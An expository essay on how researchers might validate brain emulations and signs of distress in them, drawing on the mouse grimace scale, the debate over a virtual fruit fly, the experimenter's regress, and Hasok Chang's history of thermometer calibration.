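# Epistemic iteration and triangulation in validating brain emulations and the signs of their distress

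## Brain emulations, their fidelity and signs of distress

A brain emulation is a computational model intended to match a particular brain's components and internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. The project took its present shape in 2008, when Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for emulating whole brains. Neuroscientists want to use emulations to test theories of how circuits produce behaviour, clinicians could try out treatments on them, and some enthusiasts hope eventually to copy human minds into computers. Working models so far cover worms, young fish, flies and fragments of mammalian brains. Brains produce pain and fear, so a sufficiently good emulation might produce them too. Finding out whether it does requires evidence that the emulation is accurate and signs of distress that are valid in it, and establishing each depends partly on the other.

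An emulation needs a wiring map, recordings of activity and a program that combines them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes how researchers produce and combine these. To get the map, or connectome, researchers fix a dead brain, slice it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, image the sections under an electron microscope and trace each neuron and its synapses, the contacts through which neurons signal to one another. The recordings have to come from a living brain. Experimenters insert electrodes or make neurons carry a fluorescent substance that brightens when the cells are active. Modellers then represent each neuron by equations, take the connections from the map, and adjust the remaining numbers until the model's activity resembles the recordings. They hold back some recordings to test the model.

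The same authors follow Sandberg and Bostrom in separating emulation from simulation. Both give the same outputs as the original for the same inputs, but an emulation does so by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, while a simulation can do so by any means. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could write convincingly in the diarist's voice, but it would probably invent a plausible memory if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions. A true emulation of the diarist would retrieve the actual memory or report that there was none. The two might be impossible to tell apart on questions the diary does cover, so good imitation is weak evidence of emulation.

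According to the survey's companion website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a model counts as a brain emulation only if it includes nearly all the neurons, follows an accurate map of the synapses, distinguishes types of cell, treats each neuron as at least a single point that sums its inputs, and runs on the timescale of neural firing. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons requires considerably more for an emulation to be biologically faithful, including connections that grow and disappear, interacting chemical signalling systems and a virtual body. He judges that no existing model is fully biologically accurate.

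### Where the work stands in late 2026

Mapping is far ahead of recording. The table shows the state of both in autumn 2025, with figures from Zanichelli and colleagues and, for the fly and human recordings, from Schons. The mouse figure is a range because the two sources differ slightly.

| Animal | Neurons | Largest share in one single-cell recording | Wiring map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | about 50% | about ten complete |
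| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | about 80% | whole brain imaged, tracing under way |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | about 1% | complete for both sexes |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 1–2% | 1 mm³ of visual cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | close to 0% | about 1 mm³ of cortex (0.00007% of the brain) |

Even the zebrafish figure overstates what the technique can do. Experimenters hold the larva's head still in a gel and take roughly one picture of the brain per second, about a hundred times too slow for its fastest neurons. The fly brain is hard to image because air-filled breathing tubes scatter the light and the cells are tiny. No one has yet recorded 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution.

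The maps keep improving. In September 2026 a consortium published the wiring of a male fly's entire central nervous system, 166,700 neurons, with brain and nerve cord joined through an intact neck. The reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). Such a map gives the number of synapses between two neurons but, as Mineault (2026) points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, it omits how much current each synapse passes, how long the signal takes, and the electrical properties of the neurons themselves. When experimenters stimulated neurons in a worm's head one at a time and measured the effect across 23,433 pairs, signals often took routes that the worm's wiring map did not predict, because neurons also influence one another chemically outside their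 synapses.

Emulations of the human brain are mostly still plans. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a project to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists plan to collect over five years. It also reports doubts about whether the project is feasible or would be useful.

### The embodied fly of March 2026

The best-known claim to have emulated an animal came from Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up. Its video showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean dust off its antennae, and eating. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg (2026), called the fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy".

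The brain behind the video was mostly older work. In 2024 Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering and an owner of shares in it (he is also a co-author of the 2025 survey), had published with colleagues a model of about 127,400 fly neurons. Each one is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit: it adds up its inputs, loses charge steadily, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The strength of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i* is

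w_ij = W × s_j × n_ij

where n_ij is the number of synapses, s_j is +1 or −1 depending on whether neuron *j* excites or inhibits its targets, and W is one constant for the entire brain. Shiu's team fitted only W. They set it so that driving the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 firings per second brought a particular motor neuron, which extends the fly's feeding tube, to about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. Then they compared the model with experiments on real flies, in which researchers had imaged neurons, silenced them, or switched them on with light. Of 164 predictions, 91 per cent were correct.

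That is a respectable result for a model with one adjustable number. It validates the model, but mainly for two circuits that biologists already knew well, those for feeding and for grooming the antennae. The model was also tested as a brain without a body. Andregg's 91 per cent is the same figure, and Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), reports no accuracy test of the brain and body together.

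The technical account is much more modest than the announcement. Every 15 milliseconds, the software converts events in the virtual world into activity in chosen sensory neurons, runs the brain model, and reads the activity of a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that descend from a fly's brain to its body. One of these sets forward speed and two others steer. The engineers chose the conversion from firing to movement partly by hand. Controllers that other software had already trained to imitate real flies then move the legs. The visual activity shown on one side of the video has so little influence on the behaviour that Eon calls it somewhat "decorative".

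Critics within the field focused on the controllers. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a body model with walking built in will turn almost any signal, even random noise, into something that looks like a fly walking. The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* makes the same point with a thought experiment in which three rules replace the brain (if dusty, groom; if there is sugar, feed; otherwise walk) and the video would look much the same. The demonstration included none of the roughly 15,000 nerve cord neurons that turn a command to walk into coordinated steps in a living fly.

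Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington built an absurd counterpart to Eon's system. In *The digital sphinx* they attached a model of the worm's 302 neurons to a fly's body and trained a network between the two by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program by rewarding success. The resulting fly walked. One peer reviewer called this a memorable proof that matching outputs does not establish matching internal dynamics. Others noted that the team had not tried a randomly wired network in place of the worm's, and that the worm's circuits may have supplied a usable rhythm, since worms crawl by rhythmic undulation. The sphinx also does not exactly repeat Eon's method. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon also used reinforcement learning, but Eon describes hand-chosen conversions and controllers trained by imitation.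 The objection still applies, because in both systems a trained component connects the brain model to the legs and could produce the walking itself. Shiu told the magazine that Eon's system is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

### Fidelity depends on the purpose

Fidelity is the degree to which an emulation reproduces the original brain's states and processes. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish it from their minimum requirements because a model can meet all of them and still predict the animal badly.

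Which of a brain's many states and processes an emulation must reproduce depends on what the emulation is for. The Carboncopies Foundation gives the example of the Commodore 64, a home computer of the 1980s. A modern program emulates that machine well if it reproduces the instruction set and timing closely enough to run the old software unmodified. The difference in chips doesn't matter. It is much less clear what can safely differ in a brain emulation. An emulation used to control a walking robot can perhaps leave out hunger, but one used to study how the animal fares has to include it.

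A model can therefore reproduce movement without reproducing mood. Eon concedes that "internal state, plasticity, learning, hormonal changes are largely missing" from its fly. The gaps go back to the 2024 brain model, in which neurons that release dopamine or serotonin simply excite their neighbours. In a real brain, these chemicals alter how whole circuits respond. Experience also has lasting effects on real flies. Isolation makes them more aggressive and disturbs their sleep, and a male whose courtship fails forms an aversive memory of it. A model with fixed connections and no slow chemical signals has no way to maintain such a condition. It could predict perfectly whether sugar makes a fly extend its feeding tube and still have no counterpart to the difference between an isolated fly and one from a group. The 91 per cent score doesn't measure that difference, since it comes from tests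 of something else. To answer questions about distress, a model must be faithful in whatever states distress consists of or depends on.

### Distress and its indicators

Distress here means an unpleasant felt state such as pain, fear or misery. It differs from nociception, the nervous system's detection of harmful or potentially harmful stimuli. A surgeon's knife activates nociceptive nerve fibres in a patient under general anaesthesia, who feels nothing. People with a severed spinal cord may jerk a foot away from a pinprick that they cannot feel. Distress can also occur without nociception, as in grief.

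The distinction applies to small brains and their models. Zanichelli and colleagues mention neurons in zebrafish larvae that contribute to movement in response to noxious stimuli, which is nociception with a motor response. Larvae also learn to avoid places where they have received electric shocks. This takes more than a reflex, but it does not show whether the shock felt like anything. In Eon's brain model, neurons that respond to a looming object activate neurons that trigger escape. An insect that felt nothing could have the same chain from detection to command, so the chain alone does not establish fear.

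People disagree about whether the virtual flies are conscious. "We don't know what its experience is — nobody does," Andregg wrote of Eon's virtual fly. In September 2026, after hobbyists had connected the new male wiring map to video games and at least one onlooker had worried about torture, Mineault said flatly that virtual fly brains are not conscious. He may well be right, but neither man was reporting a measurement, because there is no accepted way to measure consciousness in these systems.

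Researchers instead use distress indicators, observable features that they take as signs of felt distress. These can be behavioural, such as a dog keeping its weight off an injured leg; physiological, such as a rise in the stress hormone cortisol; neural, such as activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region that is often active when people report pain; or verbal, such as a patient rating her pain at seven out of ten. All of them can be misleading. Cortisol also rises with vigorous exercise, and people sometimes hide or exaggerate their pain. An emulation may also lack the parts that an indicator requires. For example, a model without hormones cannot show a hormonal sign, regardless of how its original would have felt.

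### Validation, calibration and gold standards

Validating a model or an indicator means showing that it represents or tracks what it is supposed to. Calibration means assessing and correcting a procedure's errors by comparing it with another procedure or with a model of how it works. Suppose a kitchen scale reads 520 grams when a cook puts a certified 500-gram weight on it. If it is 20 grams too high at other weights as well, she can calibrate it by subtracting 20 grams from every reading. If the readings also change as the battery runs down, the scale is partly tracking the battery, and no fixed correction will make it a valid measure of weight.

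Her check works because somebody has already established what the brass weight weighs. A gold standard is a procedure whose accuracy has been established in this way, so that others can be checked against it. Parts of emulation research have something close to one. If a model predicts that a certain neuron will fire, an experimenter can put an electrode on that neuron in a living animal and measure its electrical activity directly. The measurement may be laborious and covers only a few cells at a time, but it is clear what is being measured.

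Felt distress has no gold standard outside the subject's own report. To test whether a facial expression or a pattern in a brain scan tracks pain, researchers generally compare it with what volunteers say they feel. They accept these reports, despite their known faults, because no other evidence is closer to the feeling. Animals cannot give such reports. A researcher who studies mice can check whether two indicators rise together, or whether a painkiller lowers both, but she cannot compare either with an independently established measure of what the mouse feels. An emulated human could at least produce sentences about its state. Because the language model trained on the diary could do the same, a machine's complaint does not automatically deserve the same weight as a patient's.

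## Why each kind of check presupposes the other

Suppose a laboratory has emulated a mouse, including its facial muscles, and simulates an injection of acetic acid into its belly. Living mice grimace recognisably after this injection. The emulated mouse doesn't, and the researchers want to know whether it is in distress.

They were looking for the facial expression that the mouse grimace scale measures. The scale comes from *Coding of facial expressions of pain in the laboratory mouse* (2010) by Langford, Bailey and colleagues. According to Scientific American's *Mice pull pained expressions*, specialists in human facial expression compared frames from films showing mice for up to 30 minutes before and after the acid injection. After it, the mice's eyes narrowed, their noses and cheeks bulged, their ears went back and their whiskers moved. A scorer rates each of these five changes from 0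 to 2 and averages the scores.

Researchers usually check that such a score reflects pain by giving a painkiller and seeing whether the score falls, as Mota-Rojas, Olmos-Hernández and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Utility of Grimace Scales for Practical Pain Assessment in Laboratory Animals*. The magazine Discover also reports that mice with a mutation that causes severe migraine in people grimaced without any injury, and that a migraine drug stopped the grimacing. All of this evidence comes from living mice.

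### The circle

Three premises make it hard to carry the scale over to an emulation:

1. A distress indicator that works in animals is trustworthy in an emulation only if the emulation reproduces whatever links distress to the indicator.
2. Researchers judge whether the emulation reproduces that link partly by whether the expected indicators appear.
3. No third route gives direct access to the distress.

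To interpret the still face, then, the researchers need to know that the emulation is faithful in the relevant respect. A grimace when the mouse is hurt is one thing that would persuade them, but they have no separate way to find out whether it is hurt. The makers of early thermometers had a similar problem, since they had no independent way to measure temperature.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute. *The neurobiology of pain and facial movements in rodents* describes how, in a living brain, signals from an injury reach the sensory cortex, the amygdala, the hypothalamus and the motor areas that drive the muscles of the face. An emulation without those motor areas would keep a still face whatever it felt. Engineers could also produce a grimace easily by training a separate program on films of grimacing mice and attaching it to the virtual face, much as Eon attached ready-made walking controllers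 to its fly. A grimace produced this way would not show whether the emulation was in pain.

Felt pain may cause the grimace, or the injury may cause the pain and the grimace separately. In the second case, a model could include the process that leads to the grimace and omit the one that leads to the pain. Mice with damage to the front of the insula, a region of cortex associated with pain perception in people, stopped grimacing. This doesn't settle which account is right, because the damage might have removed the pain or only its expression. Some philosophers also suspect that consciousness depends on the brain's chemistry. If so, a program could copy every step from injury to grimace without feeling anything.

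Premise 3 is true of the mouse but is less of an obstacle than one might expect. Nobody has direct access to the inside of a star either. In *On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge*, Evans and Thébault (2019) use examples from astrophysics to argue that experiments can give reliable knowledge of things that experimenters can neither reach nor manipulate, if they can validate the inference in other ways. But astrophysicists can calculate what light a star should give off if their account of its interior is right. No comparably well-supported theory specifies what a mouse's nervous system does when, and only when, the mouse feels pain.

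### Fidelity checks that need no distress indicator

The second premise is the weakest. Researchers can compare an emulation with its original in many ways that have nothing to do with distress, such as checking its connections against the wiring map and its neural firing against recordings from living mice. Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, suggested a check of this sort when an interviewer for Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain* asked what would count against consciousness in an emulated animal. He mentioned internal electrical activity unlike the real animal's.

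Researchers could extend the comparison to the injury itself by recording from the insula of living mice after the acid injection and checking whether the emulation's insula fires in the same pattern. This comparison doesn't require assuming that the pattern is a sign of pain.

This makes the checks much less circular. If the emulation failed many such tests, the researchers could discount its still face without any view about grimaces. If it passed hundreds of them, they would have a reason, independent of its face, to think it faithful.

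But no emulation will match its original perfectly, so researchers have to decide which mismatches are harmless. A model could agree with every available recording and still be wrong about a slow chemical signal that distress depends on. To know that the signal matters, researchers have to know what distress in mice depends on, which they learn largely by damaging a brain region or blocking a chemical and seeing whether the signs of pain change. The insula experiments did this, using the grimace as the sign. Distress indicators therefore influence which comparisons researchers make and how close a match they demand, even when the comparisons themselves don't use those indicators.

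If all the neurons that control the face fired as they do in the original mouse, and the virtual muscles were accurate, the grimace would follow automatically, and seeing it would add nothing to the neural evidence. The researchers would have excellent grounds for calling the emulation faithful, but they would still need an argument that the activity is felt in a computer as it is in a mouse.

### Four explanations of a still face

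For the silent mouse, the emulation is "faithful" if it reproduces both the processes that produce distress in the original and those that connect distress to the face. The face is a "valid" sign if living mice reliably make it when they have this kind of pain. The table is based on the generous assumption that a faithful emulation feels whatever its original would have felt.

| Emulation | Grimace as a sign of this pain | Why the face might stay still | Is the emulated mouse in distress? |
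|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Valid | The simulated acid did not excite the pain-sensing nerves, or did so too weakly | Probably not |
| Faithful | Not valid | A living mouse would also have hurt without grimacing | Probably |
| Not faithful | Valid | The model lacks part of what produces distress, or part of the path to the facial muscles | Perhaps, if only the path to the muscles is missing |
| Not faithful | Not valid | A living mouse would have kept a still face too, and the model does so for some other reason | Unknown |

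The observation is consistent with every row. A faithful emulation with a still face could be comfortable or in pain, depending on whether grimacing is a valid sign of that kind of pain.

The rows in which the sign is not valid describe cases that occur in real mice. According to *Methods Used to Evaluate Pain Behaviors in Rodents*, mice grimace during pain of moderate duration, such as pain after surgery, but not when a clip briefly pinches the tail, nor in some models of long-lasting pain from nerve damage. *Overview of Neurological Mechanism of Pain Profile* puts the useful range at roughly ten minutes to four hours. But duration can't be the whole explanation. In *The grimace scale reliably assesses chronic pain in a rodent model*, Akintola, Raver and colleagues (2017) constricted a nerve in the faces of rats and mice and found that grimace scores did track the lasting pain that followed.

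Acid in the belly is one of the injuries for which the scale works best, so the researchers can reasonably favour the rows in which the sign is valid. If they had simulated a tail clip, they should have favoured the other rows. The still face would be the same in both cases, so they would be relying on what they already knew about living mice, including how probable each combination was.

The tail clip also shows how a bad model can pass a test. Researchers who know that living mice don't grimace at a tail clip would predict a still face in the emulation and count that result as a success, even though a model with no pain pathway would produce the same result.

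### Errors, ambiguous failures and vicious circles

Part of this trouble affects nearly every experiment. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that physicists never test a hypothesis in isolation, so a failed prediction does not say which of the premises behind it is false. For the emulated mouse, the prediction has this form:

(F and V and A) → G

F stands for the claim that the emulation is faithful, V for the claim that the grimace is a valid sign of this pain, A for the auxiliary assumptions about how the researchers ran the test, and G for the grimace. The mouse did not grimace, so at least one of F, V and A is false, though we can't tell which from logic alone.

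A covers many conditions. The simulated acid has to affect the nerve endings as real acid does, and the researchers need the right baseline and enough observation time. Mota-Rojas and colleagues describe a comparison in which uninjured mice of the common C3H/He strain had higher grimace scores than two other strains, so a baseline from the wrong strain could hide a change. They also describe a study of rats in which scoring by momentary glances became unreliable when it lasted less than two minutes. If an emulation ran a thousand times slower than a living brain, ten simulated minutes would take about a week, and the researchers might well stop too early.

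Scientists usually deal with Duhem's problem by testing the assumptions separately. *Empirical Precision and Theoretical Depth Across the Sciences* (2026) compares how far different sciences can do this, whether by testing an auxiliary assumption alone, exposing it through an intervention, or designing the experiment to exclude false ones. The mouse's keepers can do much of this for A by comparing the firing of simulated and real nerve endings in acid and by running the emulation for longer. F and V are harder to test separately in an emulation, because the keepers would like to use the grimace as part of their evidence of fidelity.

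Nor is a check circular merely because it sometimes goes wrong. Mota-Rojas and colleagues cite a finding that rats and mice had lower grimace scores when a man was present, but not when a woman was. This is an ordinary error, which researchers discovered by varying the observer, and a laboratory that knows about it can allow for it. (A simulated cage may have no human in it at all, which is another reason to expect scores to differ.)

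The circle becomes vicious when each of two claims has no support except the other. Suppose the researchers accepted an emulation as faithful solely because it grimaced at the acid, and then argued that the grimace must show pain because the emulation was faithful. The second step would add nothing to the first. It would be worse if they had adjusted the model until it grimaced. BSPS's *Tune In and Find Out* points out that simulation models typically contain free parameters that modellers have to fit to data, and a model fitted to grimaces will produce grimaces whether or not anything in it corresponds to pain. Careful research avoids this position because of the "partly" in premise 2, but only to the extent that the evidence for fidelity comes from elsewhere.

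### The experimenter's regress

In 1975 the sociologist of science Harry Collins described a similar circle in physics, which he later named the experimenter's regress, as he recalls in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (2016). His best-known critic, the philosopher and historian of physics Allan Franklin, summarises the idea in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1999): a correct outcome is one that comes from a good apparatus, and a good apparatus is one that gives the correct outcome.

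Collins's main example was the early search for gravitational waves, which are ripples in spacetime. Joseph Weber said his detectors had registered them, but six other experiments found nothing. A quiet detector is hard to interpret for the same reason as a quiet mouse, since there may have been nothing to detect or the detector may not have worked. Nobody had observed a gravitational wave before, so nobody could test a detector on a known one. Collins concluded that the experiments could not end the dispute, so physicists ended it by negotiation, in which careers and social interests played a part.

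Franklin thinks they had better reasons than that, and Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) lists them. Weber's critics exchanged data and computer programs. They reanalysed their own data with his preferred method and still found no waves. They also fed pulses of known energy into their detectors and recovered them, which neither Weber nor anyone using his method of analysis could do. Weber admitted to a programming error that had produced false coincidences between his two detectors, and he once reported coincidences between recordings made four hours apart. Physicists had no formal rule for how many such faults were too many, but Franklin considers their judgement reasonable. *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (Perovic, 2017) attributes to him the view that calibration can validate how results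 are produced independently of how they are interpreted.

In *Paper 3*, a note on his website, Collins says that the artificial pulses need not have ended the regress, because Weber could have disputed whether they resembled gravitational waves. He adds that he never called the critics irrational. Franklin's case against Weber is still very strong, because it does not rest on the pulses alone, and a method of analysis that misses known signals is unreliable for detecting unknown ones.

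Both men are partly right about the mouse. The researchers can calibrate the emulation by driving its facial motor neurons directly. If the face doesn't move, its stillness after the acid isn't evidence either way about pain, and they have learned this without assuming anything about pain. They can also make the simulated pain-sensing nerves fire at rates recorded in living mice. If the emulation then grimaces, the path from nerve to face works, and the simulated injection is the most likely reason the face stayed still earlier.

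Collins's objection is stronger here than it was against Weber. Physicists had a theory of what a gravitational wave would do to a metal bar, so they could argue in detail about how well a pulse imitated a wave. Nobody can say with similar confidence which pattern of neural firing amounts to felt pain. Successful calibration would show that the emulation's face responds to nociception, but not whether it responds to distress.

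Philosophers have asked whether computer simulations are especially prone to the regress. A program is further removed from nature than a laboratory instrument, and its makers may have no sign that it works except that it gives the results they expected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) quotes Eric Winsberg's warning that simulation results "are not automatically reliable", and *Grounds for trust* (2019) argues that basing a simulation on well-grounded science is not enough to make it reliable. Parke (2014), however, thinks that whether experiments are better evidence than simulations depends on the case.

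Weather forecasters can compare their program's output with the next day's weather, so they don't have to trust it merely because it looks right. An emulated mouse's movements and neural firing can be tested in the same way, but its distress can't, because there is no gold standard for distress even in living mice. Researchers who study living mice can at least argue from the ancestry and chemistry that mice share with humans, who can report their pain. An emulation has only the similarities that its makers managed to build in, so the same kind of argument depends on how faithful the emulation is.

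### Sandberg's principle

We may not need to escape the circle before deciding how to treat emulations. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposed a principle of analogy for virtual animals, under which people should assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" (quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*) and treat it accordingly. He urged caution because we can't tell whether software suffers and may do serious harm if we wrongly assume that it doesn't. In a 2015 talk, *How much should we care for virtual mice?*, he suggested that an experiment too painful for a living animal may also be too painful for its emulation.

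This principle protects the silent mouse without anyone having to work out which row of the table describes it. Researchers would presume that a living mouse with acid in its belly was in pain, so they presume the same of the emulated one. The circularity between the two kinds of check hardly matters to an ethics committee deciding whether to allow the experiment at all.

It matters more once the committee considers exceptions. Sandberg would treat emulations like the corresponding animals "absent countervailing evidence", and somebody could cite the missing grimace as such evidence. If the committee accepted it, an emulated mouse whose only fault lay between its brain and its facial muscles would lose protection because it could not show pain. Evidence that an emulation is inaccurate is not evidence that it is comfortable, either. Sandberg told Ars Technica that the counterpart of an epileptic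 seizure would suggest an absence of consciousness, but he found that case closer to something worrying. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain* includes a warning that the first conscious machines could have all sorts of deficits and experience them.

The principle also doesn't distinguish degrees of distress. Suppose a laboratory gives the acid to two emulations of the same mouse, one with a model of its stress hormones and one without, and neither grimaces. The principle gives them equal standing, so the laboratory can't use it to decide which is worse off and which to attend to first.

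Treatment raises a similar problem. Sandberg has proposed virtual painkillers, which would leave out the signals that correspond to pain. Researchers would have to identify those signals and then check that leaving them out worked. The usual test in living mice is a fall in the grimace score, but the silent mouse's score is already zero. Even in an emulation that did grimace, cutting the connection to the face would remove the grimace and could leave the pain. Anaesthesia carries a similar danger, since a patient given a muscle relaxant with too little anaesthetic can lie motionless and awake.

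A laboratory also has to decide when to stop a run. Animal laboratories set humane endpoints, levels of suffering at which they intervene or kill the animal, and Mota-Rojas and colleagues discuss grimace scores as one way to recognise them. The silent mouse would never trigger a rule based on those scores. The laboratory could instead end every run after a fixed number of simulated minutes, or refuse to simulate injuries. These precautions are sensible while so little is known, but they would also rule out runs in which nothing suffers, and with them much of the pain research that might otherwise use emulations instead of living mice.

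## Epistemic iteration: how thermometers were validated before a theory of heat

A laboratory that takes all these precautions still doesn't know whether its mouse is in pain. Physicists were once in a similar position with temperature. They had instruments that responded when things got hotter, but no theory of heat good enough for deciding which one to trust. Over nearly three centuries, they developed thermometers with known errors of a small fraction of a degree. In his 2004 book *Inventing Temperature*, Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science at Cambridge, reconstructed how they did it and called the method epistemic iteration.

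### The problem of nomic measurement

In The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, Chang recalls that the book began when he wondered how anyone knows that a thermometer is correct. A mercury thermometer with evenly spaced marks is accurate only if mercury expands evenly as it warms. Checking this means plotting mercury's volume against the real temperature, which requires a thermometer that one already trusts. A theory of heat might predict how mercury expands, but nobody could test the theory without measuring temperatures.

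Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, "nomic" meaning that it concerns laws. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, gives it in four steps:

1. We want to measure a quantity X.
2. We can't observe X directly, so we infer it from something we can observe, Y.
3. The inference needs a law that gives X as a function of Y: X = f(Y).
4. We can't discover or test the form of f by experiment, because that would require knowing the values of both X and Y.

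Here X is the temperature, Y is the height of the liquid in the tube, and f is the rule for turning one into the other. Thermometer makers usually took f to be a straight line. They marked the level at the freezing point of water as 0, the level at the boiling point as 100, and divided the distance between them into equal parts. Thermometers made this way with different liquids have to agree at 0 and 100. In between they don't:

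| Mercury (°C) | Alcohol (°C) | Water (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Water does so badly partly because it shrinks as it warms from 0 to 4 °C, but we know this from better thermometers. Mercury comes first in the table only by convention, and someone who trusted alcohol could have used the same figures to show that mercury reads too high.

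Philosophers call the general difficulty the coordination problem. The equations in a theory of heat are pure mathematics until somebody connects the symbol for temperature with a procedure for measuring it. Van Fraassen (2008), in *The Problem of Coordination*, says that we can't answer the questions "What counts as a measurement of X?" and "What is X?" independently of each other.

One way out of the circle is to settle the matter by definition. The physicist Percy Bridgman held in 1927 that a concept is nothing more than the operations by which we measure it, so mercury and alcohol thermometers would define two different quantities and neither could be wrong. Others thought that scientists could choose one liquid by convention. Both proposals remove the circle, but if mercury is right by definition, no discovery could show that air is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry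 *Measurement in Science* objects that scientists choose standards on empirical grounds and later replace them with more accurate ones. They did this with temperature, so there must have been some way to improve a thermometer without first knowing the true temperature.

### Skin, thermoscopes and three buckets

The first standard for temperature was human touch. People assumed that the warmth they felt reflected a property of the objects they touched. This was reasonable because nearly everybody finds fire hotter than snow, and an object that has been near a fire feels hotter afterwards to anyone who picks it up.

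From about 1600, experimenters made thermoscopes, glass tubes in which a fluid moved as it warmed and cooled. A thermoscope had no numerical scale, so it could show that one bath was hotter than another, but not by how much. People at first trusted it as a sign of heat only because its fluid generally rose when they felt warmer and fell when they felt colder, but they then used it to correct those same sensations.

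In a classic demonstration, you hold your left hand in hot water and your right hand in cold water for a while, then put both in a bucket of lukewarm water. The lukewarm water feels cool to the left hand and warm to the right. A thermoscope in the same bucket settles at a single level, and nearly everyone concludes that the sensations are misleading.

This conclusion assumes that the bucket, once stirred, has one temperature. Without that assumption, someone could hold that the water really is cool on the left and warm on the right, and that the thermoscope merely adds a third result. Chang calls the general assumption the principle of single value: a real property has at most one value in any given set of circumstances. He treats it as part of what we mean by calling a property real, but he doesn't think that logic or experience can prove it, and he allows that such principles might be false.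 It is still useful, because it lets an experimenter who doesn't know the right answer recognise that two conflicting answers can't both be right.

The principle doesn't determine which answer to give up. People trusted the thermoscope over their skin because it was more consistent. A tube moved from the hot bucket to lukewarm water settles within a minute at the same level as one moved from the cold bucket. If glass and alcohol had behaved more like skin, nobody would have had grounds for preferring them.

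A thermoscope couldn't differ from touch about everything, either. If one had read higher in snow than in boiling water, its owner would have thrown it away. Chang calls this a principle of respect, under which a new standard has to agree with the old one well enough, though not everywhere. The thermoscope matched touch in the clear cases and differed from it mostly where a person's two hands already gave conflicting results. Chang's everyday example is a person who shivers while the reading on the wall thermometer stays the same, and who concludes that she has a fever rather than that the thermometer is broken.

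### Fixed points and the trouble with boiling

A thermoscope in London and another in Florence had no marks in common. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman kept his own standards, without reference to anyone else's. To give every instrument the same marks, makers needed fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature. The NYU notes list some strange candidates, including the greatest summer heat, the first night frost, melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory, the heat of blood (which Isaac Newton proposed along with melting snow), and the hottest water in which a person could bear to hold a hand still.

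Thermoscopes helped experimenters rule out unreliable fixed points. If a thermoscope stood at one level in a cellar in January and at another in July, either the cellar or the thermoscope had changed, and repeated trials with several tubes could show which. The experimenters assumed that a tube returned to the same level at the same temperature. They didn't have to assume that its fluid expanded evenly, so they could look for fixed points before anyone had solved the problem of nomic measurement. By the later eighteenth century, most favoured the freezing and boiling points of water.

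Boiling turned out to be much less orderly than hoped. In *The Myth of the Boiling Point*, Chang (2007) describes a thermometer from the 1750s by George Adams, instrument maker to King George III, that marks two boiling points, one at about 204 °F, where water "begins to boyle", and one at 212 °F, where it "boyles vehemently". In 1776 the Royal Society of London appointed a committee to resolve the problem. According to the University of Cambridge account of the committee's work, even the best makers' thermometers differed by two or three degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water. Air pressure was part of the cause, so the committee specified a standard pressure of 29.8 inches of mercury.

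The rest was harder. One member, the Genevan naturalist Jean-André De Luc, had found that dissolved air made water boil early. To remove the air, he shook a flask of water for four weeks while going about his daily life. The airless water reached 112.2 °C before it exploded into steam. In the 1810s the French chemist Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that water boiled at 101.2 °C in a glass vessel and at exactly 100 °C in a metal one. By 1869 a German experimenter, Georg Krebs, had heated liquid water to an estimated 200 °C at ordinary pressure. These reports surprised Chang enough that he repeated some of the experiments. He found that the boiling point differed by about 3 °C between vessels, and his own airless water reached 108 or 109 °C.

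The committee's main recommendation was to put the thermometer in the steam above the water. Its chairman, the chemist Henry Cavendish, believed that steam leaves boiling water at the same temperature however hot the water is. He reasoned that water evaporating into a rising bubble uses up heat and so cools the bubble's surroundings to the boiling point, but he couldn't calculate whether it cooled them enough. De Luc did not believe him, but the two agreed on a procedure because the readings in steam were steadier, and De Luc suggested that they "proceed with immediate tests without dwelling on causes". The University of Cambridge's *Is the steam point more fixed than the boiling point?* reports that confirmation came 65 years later, when François Marcet heated water to over 105 °C and found the steam only a few tenths of a degree above 100.

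The steam point depended on impurities that physicists had not known they needed. Around 1880 the Scottish meteorologist John Aitken showed that steam can cool well below its usual condensing temperature without turning to water if the air contains no dust. Cavendish's method worked because the air in his apparatus was dusty, as air on earth nearly always is. Similarly, water boils at a fairly steady temperature in ordinary kitchens because it contains dissolved air and the pots are rough.

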